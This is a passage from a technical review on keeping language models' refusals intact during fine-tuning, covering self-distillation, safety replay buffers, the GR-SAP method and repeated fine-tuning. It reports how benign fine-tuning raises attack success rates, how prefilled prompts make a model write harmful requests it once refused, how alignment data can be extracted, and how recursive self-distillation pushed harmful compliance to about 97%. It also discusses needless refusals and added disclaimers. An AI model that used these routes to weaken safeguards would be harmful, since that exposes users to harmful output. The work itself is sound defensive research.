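On-policy self-distillation preserved general ability best, largely because it learned little. When the student model has no knowledge of an event, it writes a wrong answer, and the teacher then has to correct text that is already wrong. Zhu and colleagues' own method learned about as much as ordinary fine-tuning but forgot nearly as much.

Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite for new facts. Their model answered 89% of questions about recent natural disasters with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. Differences in set-up could explain the conflicting results. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher the full article as well as the answer, and their training questions covered each article many times. They also found that a teacher given only the answer did worse than one given only the article.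 Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher only a short answer and had one training question per item.

Model size matters too, because small models learn less from an example in the prompt. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored below ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but about four points above it with 7 billion parameters and seven points above it with 14 billion. But size is not enough on its own. In Zhu and colleagues' test of tool use, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.6% before training with the method and 35.1% after.

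The safest choice for a developer who mainly wants to add new facts is to keep the facts in their reference wording and protect refusals with replay.

### General tests cannot replace refusal tests

Li et al., Shenfeld et al. and Zhu et al. measured only general abilities, such as knowledge, common sense and following instructions, and did not test refusals. Their results show that a method can limit forgetting, but it may not preserve refusals, which can fail while other abilities hold up.

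In Yang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on GSM8K with reference answers raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.2% to 17.9%, while scores on standard knowledge tests hardly changed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 gave no harmful answers at first, but after full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples, their ASRs were 59.6% and 85.7%. The same kind of training reduced two other recently learned skills far less.

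A drop in general ability is therefore a reason to suspect damage to refusals, but stable general scores are only weak evidence about safety. The weakness of this evidence matters most for on-policy self-distillation, which looks promising in general tests, because there is almost no published evidence on whether it preserves refusals during task training.

### Refusals and warnings in the rewrites

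The original model may refuse to rewrite some answers, especially in fields such as medicine, law and computer security. If it refuses 2% of 5,000 harmless requests, the rewritten dataset will contain 100 needless refusals, as many examples as some replay buffers hold. Training on them teaches the model to refuse requests it is supposed to learn to answer. Checking final answers would catch these refusals in maths data, but open-ended data need a separate check.

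Refusals to rewrite can also be useful. If a customer's data contain a harmful request with a harmful answer, a well-aligned model may decline to rewrite the answer. Yang's fallback rule would then put the harmful answer back into the training set. A developer should instead remove the example, or keep the request and pair it with the refusal.

Milder caution is harder to spot. A model that adds warnings to every medical answer will add them to its rewrites, and fine-tuning then reinforces the habit. Changing the rewriting prompt may help. *EOPSA* (2026), a method for safety training, gives its teacher different hidden instructions for harmful and harmless requests. For harmless ones, the teacher must answer directly, without refusing or adding safety disclaimers. A developer could add a similar line to the rewriting prompt, but only for requests that someone has confirmed are harmless.

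### The extra cost

Rewriting requires generating one answer per training example, which takes little computation for a few thousand examples. Regenerating the answers at each pass multiplies that computation by the number of passes. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long. RAFT needs a merging model and several judges, and it also generates answers during training. Zhu and colleagues' method avoids generation but still runs a teacher alongside the student.

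Rewriting task answers takes little compute compared with training a model from scratch, but replay takes even less. A few hundred safety examples add only a few per cent to the compute for a typical fine-tuning run.

### Checking a rewritten dataset

1. Count how many answers fell back to the reference. If 40% did, the dataset is only 60% rewritten and the protection will probably be weaker.

2. Test whatever a program can test. Compare final answers, run code, and check that function calls and other structured outputs contain nothing extra.

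3. For open-ended answers, list the numbers, names, dates and negations in each reference and flag rewrites that change or drop them. Have a judge model compare the rest with the references.

4. Read 100 random rewrites next to their references, including some that passed every automatic check. If 3% of the rewrites change the meaning, the chance of seeing none in 100 is about 5%.

5. Search for refusals, disclaimers and leftover phrases such as "based on the reference answer". For a harmless request, try the rewrite again or restore the reference. For a harmful one, never restore it.

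6. Compute the average log-probability of each reference and each rewrite under the original model, showing it only the question. Look at the first five tokens separately. If the rewrites are no more likely than the references, they have little chance of protecting anything.

7. Fine-tune once on the references and once on the rewrites, with the same questions and settings. Compare the task score, ASR on direct and disguised requests, and over-refusal.

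### When to add replay

Rewriting can at best preserve the original model's refusals, so a model that was unsafe to begin with needs safety examples even if its task answers are rewritten. A model that started out safe also needs them if its ASR is still above the developer's limit after training on the rewrites, as it might well be with GSM8K. Safety replay is also the better defence when many examples use the reference answer instead of a rewrite, or when the task consists mainly of new facts.

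Yang and colleagues did not test rewriting with replay, but the two should be compatible, since rewriting changes the task answers and replay adds harmful requests. The model can also write the safety responses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies on-policy training to harmful requests, with a teacher whose prompt turns unsafe responses into safe ones. It reports a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed self-written responses, with the largest gains in small models. The updates were concentrated near the early tokens that determine whether the model helps or refuses.

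Rewrites are often longer than the answers they replace, so a developer who combines rewriting with safety replay should recalculate the mixing ratio. For example, 500 refusals of 40 tokens each make up 6.3% of the response tokens when mixed with 5,000 task answers of 60 tokens each. If rewriting lengthens the task answers to 180 tokens, that share falls to 2.2%. If the loss averages over tokens, the developer would need to weight the refusals about three times as heavily to keep their influence the same.

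## Generating safety examples when the original data is unavailable

The obvious examples to replay are the ones that taught the model to refuse, but few companies publish them. In generated replay, the model instead writes both the harmful requests and the responses. The method did well in its main test. But for a model that still answered some harmful requests, most of the benefit came from correcting its bad answers, and copying its existing behaviour helped little.

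### Open weights without open data

A company can release a model's weights but keep its training data private. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta did this with the chat versions of Llama 3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open models, averaged 30 points out of 100. Fang and colleagues tested GR-SAP, their method of generated replay, on four open models, and only OLMo 2 came with public alignment data.

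### Getting a model to write requests

A chat model reads every conversation in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's message and the model's answer begin. Developers usually introduce these markers late in training, together with the alignment data, so the model associates them with that data. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user request, and they gave it that request to get a response. They collected 4 million request-response pairs this way.

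In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked how closely such text resembles the real training data. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched its published fine-tuning data for the nearest match to each, comparing meaning instead of exact wording. Many samples were near copies, such as a maths question with the same numbers but different incorrect answer choices. Counting only close matches in wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of these near copies.

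Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answers, so it is surprising that a model can also recite the requests. Barbero and colleagues speculate that gradients overlap here, as they do when refusals spread from one request to another. If the gradient for an answer points in a similar direction to the gradient for its request, learning the answer also makes the request more likely. Barbero and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

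They also trained a base OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted pairs. The resulting model matched one trained on the original data in most of eight tests, but scored 50.3% on following precise instructions, compared with the other model's 66.2%. None of the eight tests measured refusals, so the result does not show that extraction recovers a model's safety training.

Extraction from the template alone is also a poor way to collect safety examples. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the Magpie data as potentially harmful, so a developer who needs 700 harmful requests would have to generate more than 70,000 samples. Those samples could easily miss rare kinds of harmful request, since Barbero and colleagues found that models reproduced some training examples far more readily than others, especially those that resembled text from earlier training.

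Xu and colleagues steered the topic with a system prompt, such as one describing a maths assistant. But some models, including OLMo 2 and Mistral, have no place for a system prompt in their template.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) describes an earlier method for preserving general skills. The base model writes new examples by imitating samples in its prompt. The most recently fine-tuned model then rewrites the answers, and the developer keeps a varied selection for later training. Using the latest model makes sense for skills that improve with training but is risky for refusals, which fine-tuning may already have weakened.

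### How GR-SAP generates a replay buffer

GR-SAP asks directly for harmful requests and takes everything from the model as it was before fine-tuning.

1. **Ask for a refused request.** The prompt tells the model that it refused a specific request on some subject, such as theft, and asks it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. The developer also writes the start of the model's answer, up to an opening quotation mark, so that the model's next words have to be the request. Fang and colleagues did this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, which gives 19,456 candidates.

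2. **Collect responses.** Each request goes back to the model as an ordinary user message, and the model's response is recorded.

3. **Remove odd text.** A small Qwen model computes each request's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled text scores very high and repetitive text very low, so GR-SAP drops the top and bottom 5%.

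4. **Remove duplicates and irrelevant requests.** Another model compares the requests by meaning. If two have a cosine similarity above 0.85, only one stays. A request also goes if its similarity to the name of its subject is below 0.5.

5. **Correct unsafe responses.** A classifier called WildGuard flags harmful responses. For each one, the original model sees the request again, followed by "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." The new response replaces the old one.

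6. **Balance and mix.** The buffer takes equal numbers of easy examples and hard (corrected) ones until the hard ones run out. It makes up 10% of the training set, the ratio that worked best in the earlier sweep.

Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes per model on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. The developer can reuse the same buffer for later tasks.

The list of subjects has separate entries for white-collar, economic and financial crime, and for theft and property crime, so generating the same number of examples for each entry gives these overlapping subjects extra weight. Cybercrime has only one entry, although malware is one of the areas where Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken most.

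### Two ways generated data can differ from the original

Fang and colleagues split the difference between the original and generated data into two parts. Let *D* be the distribution of requests in the original safety data and μ the distribution of original responses to each request. The model generates requests from a distribution $\hat{D}$ and answers them according to its own probabilities, $P_\theta$. If *C* and $\hat{C}$ are the resulting distributions of whole request-response pairs, then

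$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C \,\|\, \hat{C}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D \,\|\, \hat{D}) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the request mismatch and the second is the response mismatch, both measured by KL divergence.

For example, suppose half of the original requests were about fraud and half about malware, but the model generates 80% fraud and 20% malware. The request mismatch is

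$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

If the original data refused 99% of requests and the model refuses 90%, the response mismatch, counting only whether each response refuses, is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.07$$

The total is about 0.29, and most of it comes from the missing malware requests. If the model never generated any malware requests, the total would be infinite.

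The equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any model and any data. But generated data can replace the original only if both terms are small, and Fang and colleagues could test this only on OLMo 2. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, to compare 10,000 examples from each dataset with OLMo 2's original safety data.

| Similarity to the original | Generated by OLMo 2 | Aegis | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
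|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.455 | 0.316 | 0.309 | 0.252 |
| Responses | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.265 | 0.249 |

The generated data were clearly closer to the original than any of the public datasets were. But a request score of 0.455 still indicates a considerable difference, and MAUVE does not directly measure either term of the equation. The response score compares each response together with its request, so it mixes the two mismatches. The equation requires the model's responses to the *original* requests, and a separate test of those would be easy to run on OLMo 2.

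The claim that both mismatches are small is an assumption for Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and there is some reason to doubt it for responses. Developers often follow supervised training with preference training or reinforcement learning to change how the model answers, so its responses may differ from the original examples.

The analysis also applies best to the data before correction, because Fang and colleagues computed the similarity scores on unprocessed data, and step 5 deliberately replaces the model's natural responses. But in their experiments, the unprocessed data helped Llama 3 very little.

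### Results on four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks: two sets of maths problems, sentence completion, common-sense reasoning and medical questions. They measured ASR, which they call the harmful score, on the same four sets of harmful requests as in the ratio sweep. The table shows averages over the four sets, and the results after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

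| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 31.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 42.21% |

Fine-tuning with generated safety examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.50% for OLMo 2 and 0.58% for Llama 3. On every model, ASR was lower with generated examples than with task data alone. It was also lower than with Aegis on OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. On Mistral, which had an ASR of 37.25% before fine-tuning, Fang and colleagues describe generated examples and Aegis only as competitive.

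Using BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, even though the team had removed every pair labelled unsafe. This suggests that filtering by label is not enough, which strengthens the earlier warning about the dataset. Even Aegis raised OLMo 2's ASR, from 0.95% to 2.53%. OLMo 2 already refused nearly every harmful request, so training on outside responses could do little to improve its safety and could easily disrupt what it had learned.

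OLMo 2 also allows a direct comparison with the original safety data, which gave an ASR of 0.60%, compared with 0.50% for the generated data. Repeated runs with the original data varied by about 0.10 points, so the two were about equal. The unprotected model's ASR was only 0.95%, which left little room for any method to show an advantage.

Two features of the tests may make the results look better than they are. OLMo 2's original safety data include material from WildGuard and WildJailbreak, and some of the test requests come from the same two collections. WildGuard's classifier was also used both to choose which responses to correct and to evaluate the final models, so its errors would affect both steps. Fang and colleagues compared the classifier with Llama Guard 3 on the original models. Both ranked the models in the same order, but Mistral's ASR was 23.60% with Llama Guard and 37.25%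 with WildGuard. The large drop for Llama 3 would probably still appear with a different classifier, but small differences between methods might not.

### Most of the gain came from correcting bad answers

To find out which steps mattered, the team fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Llama 3 on data from different stages of the process. The filters in the table are cumulative, and the last two rows show alternative ways of handling unsafe responses after all three filters have been applied.

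| Safety examples | OLMo 2: ASR | Llama 3: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Unprocessed | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Perplexity filter added | 0.54% | 5.72% |
| Duplicates removed | 0.55% | 6.24% |
| Relevance filter added | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| Unsafe responses excluded | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Unsafe responses corrected | 0.50% | 0.58% |

For Llama 3, adding the unprocessed data lowered ASR by only 0.37 points compared with using no safety examples, which is less than the usual variation between runs. The three filters made no clear difference either. Excluding unsafe responses helped somewhat, but correcting them reduced ASR by another 4.41 points, which is 77% of the total improvement.

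Fine-tuning alone raised Llama 3's ASR from 3.73% to 6.28%. Replaying only the model's safe responses reversed about half of that increase. Replaying corrected responses brought ASR well below its level before fine-tuning, which copying the model's own behaviour could not do.

For OLMo 2, the unprocessed data alone restored ASR to its original level. The model rarely gave a harmful response, so there was little to correct. Developers whose model already refuses well may therefore need only the model's unprocessed responses. With a model like Llama 3, they should put most of their effort into finding and correcting its failures.

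Correction keeps requests that the model would otherwise answer and pairs them with refusals written under an explicit instruction to refuse, which may be blunter than the model's usual ones. The ablation doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. However, in the DataRx experiments, requests that the model had previously answered protected it better than ones it already refused, even when every request had the same refusal sentence. The choice of requests therefore probably explains much of the gain.

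The loss in task performance was small. Llama 3 scored 65.3% on GSM8K with corrected responses and 67.2% with unsafe ones excluded, and the other four scores differed by less than one point.

### Self-written refusals in another test

If the model's own wording were what made generated data effective, rewriting existing safety datasets in that wording should also improve them. Zhang and colleagues tested this as a comparison for DataRx. Each model restated the reference responses in the safety data in its own words, using the rewriting method from the previous section. They also tried data from GR-SAP, chosen either at random or with DataRx. Every run added safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. The table shows average ASR over seven tasks.

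| Safety examples | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| Aegis, original responses | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, rewritten by the model | 12.22% | 20.72% | 39.90% |
| BeaverTails, original responses | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, rewritten by the model | 21.50% | 35.38% | 82.21% |
| GR-SAP, random | 11.99% | 9.97% | 53.67% |
| GR-SAP, chosen by DataRx | 3.40% | 4.73% | 50.33% |

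(The paper's text gives Llama 3's GR-SAP results as 25.21% and 19.49%, but these are the averages over all three models.)

Rewriting the Aegis examples made them less effective on all three models. For Qwen, they were slightly worse than using no safety examples. Aegis refusals are often firm, and a model that restates them in its own words may soften them or add partial help, like the chatty warning about Mount Rushmore that DataRx scored as a weakness.

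Rewriting the BeaverTails responses helped a great deal, presumably because the models declined to restate some of the harmful answers. Llama 3 gained 38 points, but Mistral, the model least likely to refuse, gained only 6. Even so, every model was less safe with the rewritten BeaverTails examples than with no safety examples. Replacing reference responses with self-written ones therefore improves safety when the references are bad but reduces it when they are good.

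The GR-SAP rows are a useful outside check. The generated data helped all three models, but randomly chosen generated examples reduced Llama 3's ASR only to 11.99%, far above the 0.58% that Fang and colleagues reported. However, Zhang and colleagues used about a tenth as much safety data as Fang and colleagues, trained with LoRA at a learning rate 100 times higher, and tested on different requests. Random Aegis examples did better than random generated ones on Llama 3 and Mistral, but worse on Qwen.

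Selection made a large difference for Llama 3 and Qwen, perhaps because DataRx ranks examples by the gap between the dataset's response and the model's own. If the model wrote the data, an easy example contains a response it would usually give, so the gap is close to zero. Only corrected examples should have a large gap, so DataRx would rank them first. If this is right, the result is further evidence that most of the benefit comes from the corrections.

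Self-written answers have a clearer advantage for harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on a model's own helpful answers led to fewer needless refusals than training on answers from an outside dataset. A sensible buffer would therefore use the model's own answers for harmless requests and corrected responses for harmful requests where the model fails.

### No measurement of over-refusal

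Fang and colleagues report no over-refusal rate in their main results or appendix. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals on XSTest only when they varied the amount of safety data, so they give no such figure for generated examples. The task scores don't show how often the models over-refuse.

GR-SAP is likely to increase over-refusal because it deliberately makes up to half of its examples hard ones, which sharply raised over-refusal in experiments by Gupta and colleagues. Its correction step also treats any request with a flagged response as one that should be refused.

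Generated requests need to be checked for harmfulness before anyone pairs them with refusals. In one published example, Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid murder scene to help with a crime novel, then agreed to help. Fang and colleagues present this as a harmful response. If the classifier flagged it, the correction step would have taught the model to refuse a novelist. Another generated request, to Qwen 2.5, is for direct access to a cloud storage system without the official login. It could come from an intruder or from a new employee who doesn't know the procedure.

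### Generating and auditing a buffer

The following procedure keeps the useful parts of GR-SAP and adds the missing checks.

1. **Choose the subjects.** Merge overlapping entries in the list, and add any harms specific to the application. Divide cybercrime and fraud into narrower subjects so that the model writes more varied requests about them.

2. **Generate from the original model.** Do this before any fine-tuning, and keep a copy of the model, the prompts and the settings. The method needs control over the start of the model's answer, which many hosted services do not allow. With such a service, take the requests from a cleaned public dataset and collect the model's responses to them instead.

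3. **Clean the requests.** Remove garbled text and near-duplicates. Also remove anything that resembles the safety tests, since the model may be repeating training data that overlap with a public benchmark.

4. **Separate harmful requests from harmless ones.** Have a judge model sort them, then read 100 of those it marked harmful. If 5% are really harmless, the chance of seeing none is about 0.6%. Move the harmless ones to the benign contrast examples and pair them with helpful answers.

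5. **Look for failures.** GR-SAP samples one response per request. Sample about ten instead, as when screening a public dataset, and treat a request as hard if any response is harmful. This should also ease the shortage of hard examples.

6. **Correct the failures and check the corrections.** A weakly aligned model may not refuse even when told to. Run the classifier again on the new responses, and write refusals by hand for any that remain unsafe. Where a short reason would be more useful than a stock refusal, ask the model for one specific to the request.

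7. **Check what is missing.** Count the examples by subject, by question or instruction, and by direct or disguised wording. Compare the counts with a public dataset such as Aegis, and fill the gaps with public requests and checked refusals. A model cannot be relied on to generate kinds of harm it never learned to recognise.

8. **Build the contrast examples.** Make matched harmless versions of some of the harmful requests, as described earlier, and have the original model answer them. Add a sample of ordinary requests from template-only generation, which produces them in large numbers. Verify that every answer is helpful.

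9. **Compare four runs.** Fine-tune with no safety examples, with generated examples whose unsafe responses were excluded, with corrected examples, and with a cleaned public dataset. Keep the number of safety examples the same in the last three. Measure ASR with a different judge from the one that selected the corrections, and measure over-refusal on XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and real user requests. If correction lowers ASR only slightly but raises over-refusal a lot, use the run with unsafe responses excluded.

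## Repeated fine-tuning and drift in generated examples

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times as new tasks arrive, and refusals can weaken further each time. In the most thorough test so far, replaying one fixed refusal buffer kept harmful answers rare through three tasks, regardless of their order. Regenerating the buffer from the latest version of the model is riskier, because the new examples can copy damage from earlier rounds. No published test appears to have regenerated a refusal buffer over several rounds of task fine-tuning, so the evidence against doing this comes from related experiments.

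### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on code, German news summaries and science questions in all six orders. The table shows ASR without replay and with DER++, which combines supervised replay and logit distillation. Before fine-tuning, ASR was 5.8% for Llama and 52.1% for Mistral.

| Task order | Llama: after 1 task | Llama: after 2 | Llama: after 3 | Llama: after 3, DER++ | Mistral: after 3 | Mistral: after 3, DER++ |
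|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 76.2% | 6.2% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 2.1% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% | 1.2% | 74.6% | 6.7% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 73.8% | 6.2% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% | 0.8% | 67.1% | 8.3% |
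| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% | 0.8% | 62.5% | 8.8% |
| Average | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% | 1.1% | 68.7% | 7.4% |

Without replay, every fine-tuning sequence made the model less safe, and most of the damage came early. Llama's average ASR rose by 17 points in the first round, 7 in the second and 4 in the third.

Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. Both models ended up least safe when science came last. Llama's ASR was 10.4% after a first round of science questions, and averaged 47.7% after the two sequences that ended with science. Much of that gap came from the two earlier tasks, since the science round itself added 4.6 points when it came first and 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last.

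Fine-tuning on code last lowered Llama's ASR, in one case from 38.8% to 24.6%. Right after code training, the model might be answering harmful requests with text too garbled or irrelevant to count as harmful, rather than refusing them again.

Repeated training on a single task also raised ASR. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another, with the same total number of updates as a single round on all 5,000. Llama's ASR rose by 22.9 points, about the same as in the single round (24.6). Mistral's rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7.1 in the single round, perhaps because each new round returns the learning rate to its peak. Each result comes from one run, but they suggest that the number of rounds can matter as well as the amount of data.

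With DER++ and the same 500 replay examples in every round, both models finished below their original ASR in all six orders. They also forgot less of the earlier tasks, with an average loss of at most 1.2 points with replay and 2.3 without. With DER++, the way Mistral refused barely changed between rounds. Removing the refusal direction, the pattern inside the model that refusals partly depend on, eliminated 28%, 31% and 30% of its refusals after one, two and three tasks.

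DER++ preserved Gemma 2 9B's safety but did not improve it. The model's ASR was 2.1% at the start and between 1.7% and 2.5% at the end. On a different set of harmful requests, Llama's ASR rose slightly, from 4.1% to 4.7%. Over-refusal remained the main drawback. Mistral refused 61.5% of OR-Bench-Hard on average, up from 13.0%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over-refusal only before the first task and after the last, so it is unclear whether over-refusal builds up from round to round.

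### Five domains in a row

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a longer sequence of domains. They trained it with LoRA on medicine, law and code, then extended the sequence to finance and science, with 5,000 examples for each domain. Their safety score averages three measures: refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

| Training | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
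|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% BeaverTails mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The unprotected model lost 47.8 points over the first three domains. Refusals make up a third of the score, so they can account for at most 33.3 of those points. Truthfulness or bias must have worsened too. The decline is therefore good evidence that damage accumulates, but a poor measure of how quickly refusals disappear.

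It also differs from the Llama 3 results in that the losses grew over the first three rounds (13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points) instead of shrinking, and the order of the first three domains mattered little, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders. Order may have mattered little because the score averages three measures, which could hide differences in refusals, or because medicine, law and code do similar amounts of damage.

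Mixing in BeaverTails slowed the decline by about half. That figure probably understates what replay can do, because many BeaverTails answers are harmful and Guo and colleagues do not report removing them from this comparison.

SafeAnchor identifies the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safe responses, about eight per layer, and removes most of each task update's component along them. It also adds a loss that keeps the model's outputs on safety examples close to those of the model from the previous round. After each domain, it tests refusals and, if they have fallen too far, briefly trains on safety examples. The score still fell by about two points per domain.

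### Frozen, regenerated and corrected buffers

A developer who plans several rounds of fine-tuning can handle the replay buffer in three ways.

- Freeze it. The original model supplies the responses or logits once, and every round replays them.
- Regenerate it. The current model writes a new buffer before each round, and the developer uses it as it is.
- Regenerate and correct it. The current model writes the buffer, but the developer repairs unsafe responses or anchors the buffer to older data, for example by keeping the original examples in it.

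A toy case shows how the three can diverge. Suppose that a model refuses every harmful request at first, and that each round preserves 97% of the refusals in its buffer. Let *R* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses after round *k*, and *c* the share of unsafe responses that the developer corrects before the next round. Then

$$R_{k+1} = 0.97\,\big(R_k + c\,(1 - R_k)\big)$$

The buffer reproduces the current model's behavior, including its faults, when *c* = 0, and contains only refusals when *c* = 1, like a buffer frozen from the original model.

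| Buffer | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated, uncorrected | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| Regenerated, half of failures corrected | 97% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Frozen | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The pattern in each row matters more than the invented 97% figure. Losses compound when each round uses the previous round's result as its target, and they level off when the target is repeatedly corrected, even partially.

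SafeAnchor's scores follow the top row fairly closely, with each round keeping about 97.8% of the previous round's score. The loss on its outputs compares each model with the one just before it, so this loss never pulls the model back towards the original. That may explain part of the steady decline, but the method also reuses fixed safety examples, and nobody has tested it with the original model as the reference.

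(Fang and colleagues use the phrase "safety drift" in describing GR-SAP, but they mean the small changes in ASR as they added filters to a single generated buffer, not changes from one round to the next.)

### How model collapse applies to refusals

The best-known evidence about models trained on their own output concerns ordinary text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well, but the decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

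Model collapse can occur when each model is trained on examples generated by the previous one. The main cause is sampling. A finite sample can miss rare material, and the next model cannot learn what the sample left out, so rare material disappears first.

In a replay buffer, the rare material might be an unusual kind of harmful request. Suppose 5 of 500 requests concern malware, and each new buffer is a random sample of 500 that follows the proportions of the last one. The chance that no malware requests remain is under 1% after the first round but about 42% after ten, and once they are gone, this process would not bring them back.

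However, sampling alone doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to refuse. If a model already refuses a request 96% of the time, repeated copying would more often remove the rare harmful answer than the refusal. Sampling is more likely to narrow the buffer to fewer subjects and more uniform wording, and repetitive refusals seem to contribute to over-refusal. The steady loss of refusals in the toy case comes from the task training in each round.

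Keeping the old data largely prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors rose with every round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all earlier data, including the original stories. Dataset size alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets without the original stories still got worse, though more slowly.

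Their mathematical analysis uses a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so after *n* rounds the total is proportional to *n*. If data accumulate, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much, because its errors are diluted among all the earlier data. The total is then proportional to

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

After ten rounds, the total is 10 units with replacement and about 1.55 with accumulation. Accumulation gave weaker protection in a test with images of faces, where errors still grew, though slowly.

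Selecting generated data carefully may also help. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which imperfect checkers prevented collapse by choosing the better samples. This fits the toy case, where correcting only half of the failures was enough.

Researchers have also used generated replay to keep language models from forgetting earlier tasks. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained one model both to solve tasks and to generate examples of them. Before each new task, they had the current model generate examples of the earlier tasks, then trained it on those examples along with the new data. Over five tasks, it performed only 2–3% worse than a model trained on all the tasks together. So regeneration from the current model can work over a few rounds, at least for skills that are easy to score.

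Two later papers, *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning* (2022) and *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022), address the problem that generated examples do not always belong to the task they are meant to represent. In a safety buffer, the equivalent mistake would be a harmless request paired with a refusal. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) adds that generated replay can do no better than replaying a few real examples.

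LAMOL also divides a fixed number of generated examples equally among the earlier tasks. With 5,000 new examples and 1,000 generated ones, all 1,000 would be for refusals if they were the only earlier task, but only 200 would be if they were one of five. The added tasks would automatically lower the mixing ratio for refusals from 16.7% to 3.3%. Developers can avoid this by setting the share for refusals separately.

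### Models trained repeatedly on their own refusals

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the closest test of regenerated refusals, using 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B initially refused or answered safely. In the version with the largest effect, each training step had three parts.

1. The current model answered a request with a harmless cue added, such as the word "Excellent".
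2. Training pulled the model towards the same token probabilities when the cue was absent.
3. The updated model then wrote the next answer.

The training data therefore began as safe answers. Yet after only four to six passes through the 20 requests, the rate of complying with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. Qwen3's rate also rose when comments from a simulated user replaced the fixed cue. It reached as much as 55% when the user praised the model's answers, including refusals, and 64% when the user only stated a preference for clear explanations before each answer.

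The rise in compliance came from updating the teacher along with the student. Compliance did not rise when the original model stayed fixed as the teacher. It fell slightly when the researchers trained on the original model's first answers, which is much like replaying a frozen buffer.

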